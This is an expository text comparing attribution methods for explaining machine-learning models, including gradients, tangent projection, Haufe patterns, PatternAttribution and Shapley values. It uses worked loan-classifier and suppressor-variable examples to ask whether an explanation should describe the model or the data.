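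In the normalization example, L(x) is 1 divided by the input's length. The gradient, (0.128, −0.096), is the sum of (0.2, 0), which DAVE keeps, and (−0.072, −0.096), which it drops. Multiplying (0.2, 0) elementwise by the input gives (0.6, 0), the same result as the LRP rule. DAVE then processes 50 slightly rotated, noisy copies of the image, rotates each result back, and averages them to remove the grid patterns that come from cutting images into patches.

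On four ImageNet transformers, the highest point of the DAVE map fell on the object in 51 to 66 per cent of cases, compared with 37 to 58 per cent for AttnLRP and 30 to 33 per cent for Input × Gradient. SmoothGrad reached only 30 to 34 per cent, so averaging over noise alone can't explain the improvement. When Wróbel and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the model's score stayed high longest with DAVE's ranking.

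The comparison may understate AttnLRP's performance, because Wróbel and colleagues generally used default settings and AttnLRP depends on a well-chosen γ. The term DAVE drops is a real part of the network's sensitivity. If an image patch affects the prediction only by directing attention to another patch, treating the attention weights as fixed gives the first patch no credit.

### Redundant components

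Gradients can also misrank components that back each other up. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short sequences of numbers, then tested them on longer ones. Ye ranked each network's 20 components twice, once by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights and once by how much accuracy fell when a component's output was replaced with its average. Weight gradients are commonly used to guide pruning, but they differ from both input gradients and attribution patching.

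The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and one sorting network had a correlation of −0.18. Gradients ranked many components in the early layers too high and many in the last layer too low.

For sorting, redundancy explains much of the disagreement. Removing one supposedly overrated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a network's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the loss from a single component. Networks had about 3.5 overrated attention heads each, so the individual losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss was roughly four times that.

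Removing one component at a time is also a doubtful standard because components can be redundant. If two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, even if the network depends on that job. When Ye removed the two most overrated components together from the sorting networks, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated ones. The gradient had ranked these groups in the right order, although the results varied widely between networks. In the reversal networks, accuracy fell by 10.1 points for the overrated pair and 36.4 for the underrated pair, so the gradient did undervalue important components there.

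## Should an explanation describe the model or the data?

Projecting a gradient onto the tangent space discards the network's response to inputs that never occur. This improves the explanation only if that response doesn't matter, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

On one view, explanations should follow the data, so two models that agree on all real inputs should get the same explanation. A refused loan applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. The original and disguised loan classifiers give the same score to every applicant whose taxes match their income, so the difference between their gradients can't explain her refusal. That difference can also arise without anyone choosing it, because random initial weights can survive training in directions normal to the data.

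The argument for describing the model is that a classifier is defined on the whole input space and will eventually receive inputs that nobody planned for. A woman with a scaled income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax gets a score of −0.85 from both classifiers, so the bank refuses her a loan. If she falsely reports her tax as 0.199, the disguised classifier raises her score to 0.15 and she gets the loan, while the original classifier's score doesn't change. If the government raised the tax rate from 40 to 41 per cent, the disguised classifier would lower the score of a man with the same income from 0.95 to −4.05. A reader could spot both risks from the derivative of −1000 for taxes, but projection hides it.

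Adversarial examples exploit this kind of sensitivity in image classifiers. Bordt and colleagues measured a tangent fraction of 0.31 on MNIST32, which means that a small step along the full gradient changes the logit about 3.2 times as much as a step of the same length along the tangent component. Anyone defending such a classifier against such attacks needs to know about the normal component.

Both sides agree on the derivatives but disagree about which inputs an explanation has to cover. The answer depends partly on who can send inputs to the model.

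### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Following the data has a cost even for the original loan classifier, which gives taxes a weight of 0. The method of Anders and colleagues subtracts the part of its gradient that points along the normal vector (0, 0.4, −1):

(0.9, 0.1, 0) − (0.04/1.16) · (0, 0.4, −1) ≈ (0.9, 0.086, 0.034).

Taxes now receive credit, although the model never uses them. This is an error as a description of the model, and it violates the axiom that a feature the function doesn't depend on gets zero credit, but it is defensible as a description of how the model behaves on real applicants. A classifier with a weight of 0.25 on taxes and 0 on income would give each applicant the same score as this model does, so nobody could tell from the bank's decisions which of the two features the model uses.

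The exact split between income and taxes is harder to defend because it depends on the units. With the units above, multiplying the projected gradient by the features of an applicant with an income of 0.5 gives 0.043 for income and 0.007 for taxes. If the bank records taxes in units a tenth as large, the same calculation gives 0.003 for income and 0.047 for taxes, though the total is still 0.05. The split changes because rescaling one feature changes which directions are at right angles to the data.

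*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports the opposite problem, in which gradients assign importance to a variable that has no effect within the data's support (the set of inputs that can occur). Its models forecast a series from two past values, x₁ and x₂, and in the data x₂ is always δ times x₁. One model computes βx₂, and another computes βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The added term is zero on all real data, but its derivative with respect to x₁ is −γδ. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad gave x₁ a score of 0 in the plain model and 0.25 in the altered one, while Integrated Gradients gave it 0 and 0.20. The paper counts the nonzero scores as failures because the two models make identical forecasts for every input that can occur.

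The altered model is built in the same way as the disguised loan classifier, so nonzero scores are expected. But the claim that only x₂ affects the forecast doesn't follow from the paper's own criterion. Under that criterion, a feature matters only if the forecast still depends on it once all the other inputs are known. Anyone who knows x₁ also knows x₂, so x₂ fails the test too, which leaves the forecast unexplained. Projection instead splits β equally between the two values when δ = 1. So when features determine one another, deciding to follow the data isn't enough to settle how to explain the forecast.

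### Features that only cancel noise

Even when the data leave no direction undetermined, explaining the model can differ from explaining the data. Suppose we want to predict the signal from two features, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise. The model x₁ − x₂ does this exactly. Its gradient, (1, −1), correctly shows that the model relies on both features equally, but x₂ on its own contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

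In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example, with a heartbeat as the noise, to warn brain researchers. A surgeon who took large weights as a sign of where a brain function is located might cut in the wrong place. But someone building a brain-computer interface needs those weights, because they extract the signal most accurately.

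A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in x₁, but the noise in the two features is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂, the suppressor, twice the weight of x₁. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights of a model, which they call a filter, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each feature. For a single output f, the pattern is

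aⱼ = covariance(xⱼ, f) / variance(f).

In a linear model, the covariance of xⱼ with f is the sum of xⱼ's covariances with all the features, each multiplied by that feature's weight. Suppose the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. The covariance with f is then 5 · 1 + 4 · (−1) = 1 for x₁ and 4 · 1 + 4 · (−1) = 0 for x₂. The variance of f is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in x₁. If the features are uncorrelated, each covariance is the feature's variance times its weight, so weights and patterns pick out the same features.

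Patterns depend on the model only through its outputs for real data, so disguising the loan classifier can't change them. The table compares the three kinds of explanation. The loan entries are calculated assuming equal numbers of men and women, with incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of gender. The last column gives covariances that aren't divided by the output's variance.

| Model | Input gradient | Tangent projection | Pattern |
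|---|---|---|---|
| Original loan classifier | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | (0.9, 0.008, 0.003) |
| Disguised loan classifier | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | (0.9, 0.008, 0.003) |
| x₁ − x₂, continuous signal | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ − x₂, signal always −1 or 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

If the signal is continuous, the data fill the whole plane, so every direction is tangent and projection leaves the gradient unchanged. If the signal takes only two values, the data lie on two parallel lines, one per class. The gradient of a perfect classifier is then normal to both lines, so projection reduces it to zero. Projection does not produce the pattern in either case.

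Brain imaging researchers still use the method. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from the connections between 400 brain regions, and explains the need for it with a similar two-variable example.

### Signal and distractor in deep networks

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) extended patterns to deep networks. It divides an input into a signal, which varies with the output, and a distractor, which contains no information about the output. In the example above, the signal direction is (1, 0) and the distractor direction is (1, 1), because the noise enters both features equally. The weights must be perpendicular to the distractor to cancel it, which gives (1, −1). If the noise were twice as strong in x₂, the distractor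 direction would be (1, 2) and the best weights would be (1, −0.5), even though the signal had not changed. So the distractor can largely determine the direction of the gradient.

This suggests another source of noise in attributions. With a signal of 1 and a distractor of 10, the features are 11 and 10, and Input × Gradient gives 11 and −10. The distractor cancels when these attributions are summed, but it accounts for most of their magnitude. The same could happen in every layer of a deep network.

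Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a pattern for every unit from the training data, using the covariance between the unit's inputs and its output. For ReLU units, they estimate the pattern separately for the inputs that activate the unit. PatternNet then shows the signal by running the ordinary backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution shows contributions by replacing each weight with the product of weight and pattern. In the two-feature example, that product is (1, 0), so only x₁ receives credit.

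Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on VGG-16 by subtracting each unit's estimated signal from its input and checking how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the unit's output. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction was hardly better than using a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more of the information about the output. This supports the claim that weights and signals differ in deep networks. It is weaker evidence that the patterns are the right explanation, because the researchers derived them by optimising the same criterion used in the test.

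They also replaced patches of the image with their average colour, starting with the highest-ranked patch. The network's confidence fell fastest when PatternAttribution ranked the patches. But simple linear patterns, which don't treat active and inactive units separately, did worse than Input × Gradient. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how one estimates the signal.

The distinction also limits a theoretical claim about robust networks. Srinivas and colleagues state that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies on the signal manifold and so ignores distractors. The suppressor example is a counterexample, because the best classifier has to respond to x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁. The claim holds if signal and distractor are independent within each class, as an object and an unrelated background might be.

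*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies the idea to individual predictions of nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one input and converts that model's weights into a pattern. On a benchmark of artificial images, with each method's settings extensively tuned, PatternLocal assigned less false importance to suppressors than other methods did.

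### Do large derivatives mark the useful pixels?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the common assumption that pixels with larger derivatives matter more. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the derivative, trained one new network on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked, and compared the two networks' accuracy.

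For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest derivatives gave better accuracy than those with the largest when less than 40 per cent of the pixels were kept. For a small fully connected network, ranking pixels by derivative helped on photographs of house numbers but was no better than random on pictures of clothing. With adversarially trained networks, the highest-ranked pixels were clearly more useful on all four datasets. But like other tests that retrain a network, this one measures which pixels are useful for the task, so a poor result doesn't show that the gradient misdescribes the original network.

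Their second experiment tested more directly whether gradients reflect what the network uses. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained the same square pattern in every image. The networks classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly, and blacking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit.

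Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage: the gradient for one image also highlights places where the deciding feature appears in other images. They prove that it occurs in a very wide network with one hidden layer. A simplified version of their data shows why. Each input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 or −1 and equals the label. The function

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

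classifies every input correctly, and its derivative is 1 at all five positions, including the four that are empty. This is true of the model, because a number at any of those positions would change the output. It is misleading as an account of which position decided this particular prediction.

The same example suggests why robust training helps. An attacker who can shift every number by 0.35 can lower the sum by 1.75, enough to reverse any prediction. A function that ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5 at each position withstands this attack, and its derivative is zero at the empty positions.

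### The same dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values, another popular form of attribution, come from game theory and don't require gradients, but their users have had much the same argument. To compute them, we reveal the features of an input one at a time, record how each one changes the expected output, and average over all orders. The result depends on how we fill in the features still hidden. We can draw them from the data without regard to the features already revealed, which gives marginal Shapley values, or only from cases that match those features, which gives conditional Shapley values.

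*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) summarises the positions. Janzing and colleagues (2019) favour the marginal version because the conditional one can credit features the model doesn't use. Frye and colleagues (2019) object that the marginal version evaluates the model on impossible inputs off the data manifold. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when features are independent.

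One applicant in the loan example is a man with an income of 0.7, when the average is 0.5. In every version, gender receives 0.9 of the difference between his score and the average applicant's. The table shows how the remaining 0.02 is divided between income and taxes.

| Shapley values | Original: income | Original: taxes | Disguised: income | Disguised: taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.02 | 0 | 80.02 | −80 |
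| Conditional | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Causal | 0.02 | 0 | 40.02 | −40 |

The marginal values correctly show which inputs each classifier uses, but they make the disguised classifier look as if it decided entirely on finances. The conditional values reveal the disguise, with the drawback that they also credit taxes in the original classifier. Their equal split doesn't depend on the units, unlike the tangent projection's.

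The last row follows *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which uses cause and effect to fill in the hidden features. The result equals the marginal one if two features are correlated only because of a common cause, and the conditional one if they influence each other. Here income determines taxes but not the reverse, so revealing a tax payment alone leaves income at its average. This again describes an impossible applicant, so the disguise still works. An asymmetric variant always reveals causes before their effects, and gives 0.02 for income and 0 for taxes in both classifiers. It needs causal knowledge that can't be obtained from the model and its outputs.

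Conditional values don't solve the suppressor problem. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 in the earlier example, the predictor outputs 1, and the marginal values are 3 and −2. If signal and noise are normally distributed with mean 0, someone who knows only x₁ would expect a signal of 3 · 1/5 = 0.6, and someone who knows only x₂ would expect 0. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional values of 0.8 and 0.2. The suppressor still gets credit because it is informative once x₁ is known. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive this result for both kinds of Shapley value in a similar model in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, and find that gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME also credit the suppressor. Tests that delete a feature and measure the loss of accuracy credit it too, since the model predicts worse without it.

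### Debugging, auditing, recourse and discovery

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers should define the question formally before designing a method to answer it.

A developer who is debugging a model needs to know everything it responds to, including suppressors and normal directions. If the sensor for x₂ breaks and always reads 0, the predictor x₁ − x₂ outputs the signal plus all the noise. The gradient, (1, −1), shows this dependence on x₂, while the pattern, (1, 0), does not. But the developer can't tell from the gradient alone whether a feature is a suppressor or a spurious clue, such as a watermark that happens to accompany one class, and must also check how the feature relates to the target in the data.

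An auditor checking a hiring model for discrimination may need to know both whether the model would treat a man and a woman with the same test score differently and whether men and women receive different outputs on average. The derivative with respect to gender measures the first, and the pattern for gender measures the second. Suppose a test favours men, so that a score equals ability plus 5 for men and ability minus 5 for women. A model that subtracts this bias outputs ability alone. Its derivative for gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, is −5, but the pattern is zero if men and women have the same average ability. Neither measure determines which kind of equal treatment is fair.

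Conditional Shapley values can also help find indirect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which wasn't an input, because it correlates with features that were. A sensitive feature that a developer had deliberately excluded could receive credit in the same way, although a simple correlation analysis would reveal this too.

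Recourse means telling people what to change to get a different decision. Chen and colleagues argue that this calls for an explanation of the model. They trained a classifier on real loans and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when features were ranked by their marginal values than by their conditional values. But for a linear model, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change this test produces, so the result was almost guaranteed. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others. With the disguised loan classifier, an honest applicant can't lower her taxes without lowering her income, so only the combined effect of 0.1 per unit of income is useful to her. Good advice therefore requires knowing which changes are possible and what else they would alter.

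Haufe and colleagues add that a change can improve the model's output without improving the outcome the model predicts. For example, treating a symptom may lower a predicted risk without affecting the disease.

In scientific discovery, the model is only a means of learning about the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they also credit genes the model left out. Marginal values did similarly well with a less sparse model, which took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. Changing the model can be a faster way to learn about the data than changing the explanation.

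Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. This rules out suppressors, but also some real causes. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is independently present in half the population. Neither variant alone predicts the disease, so a perfect model's pattern is zero for both, although together they determine who gets the disease.
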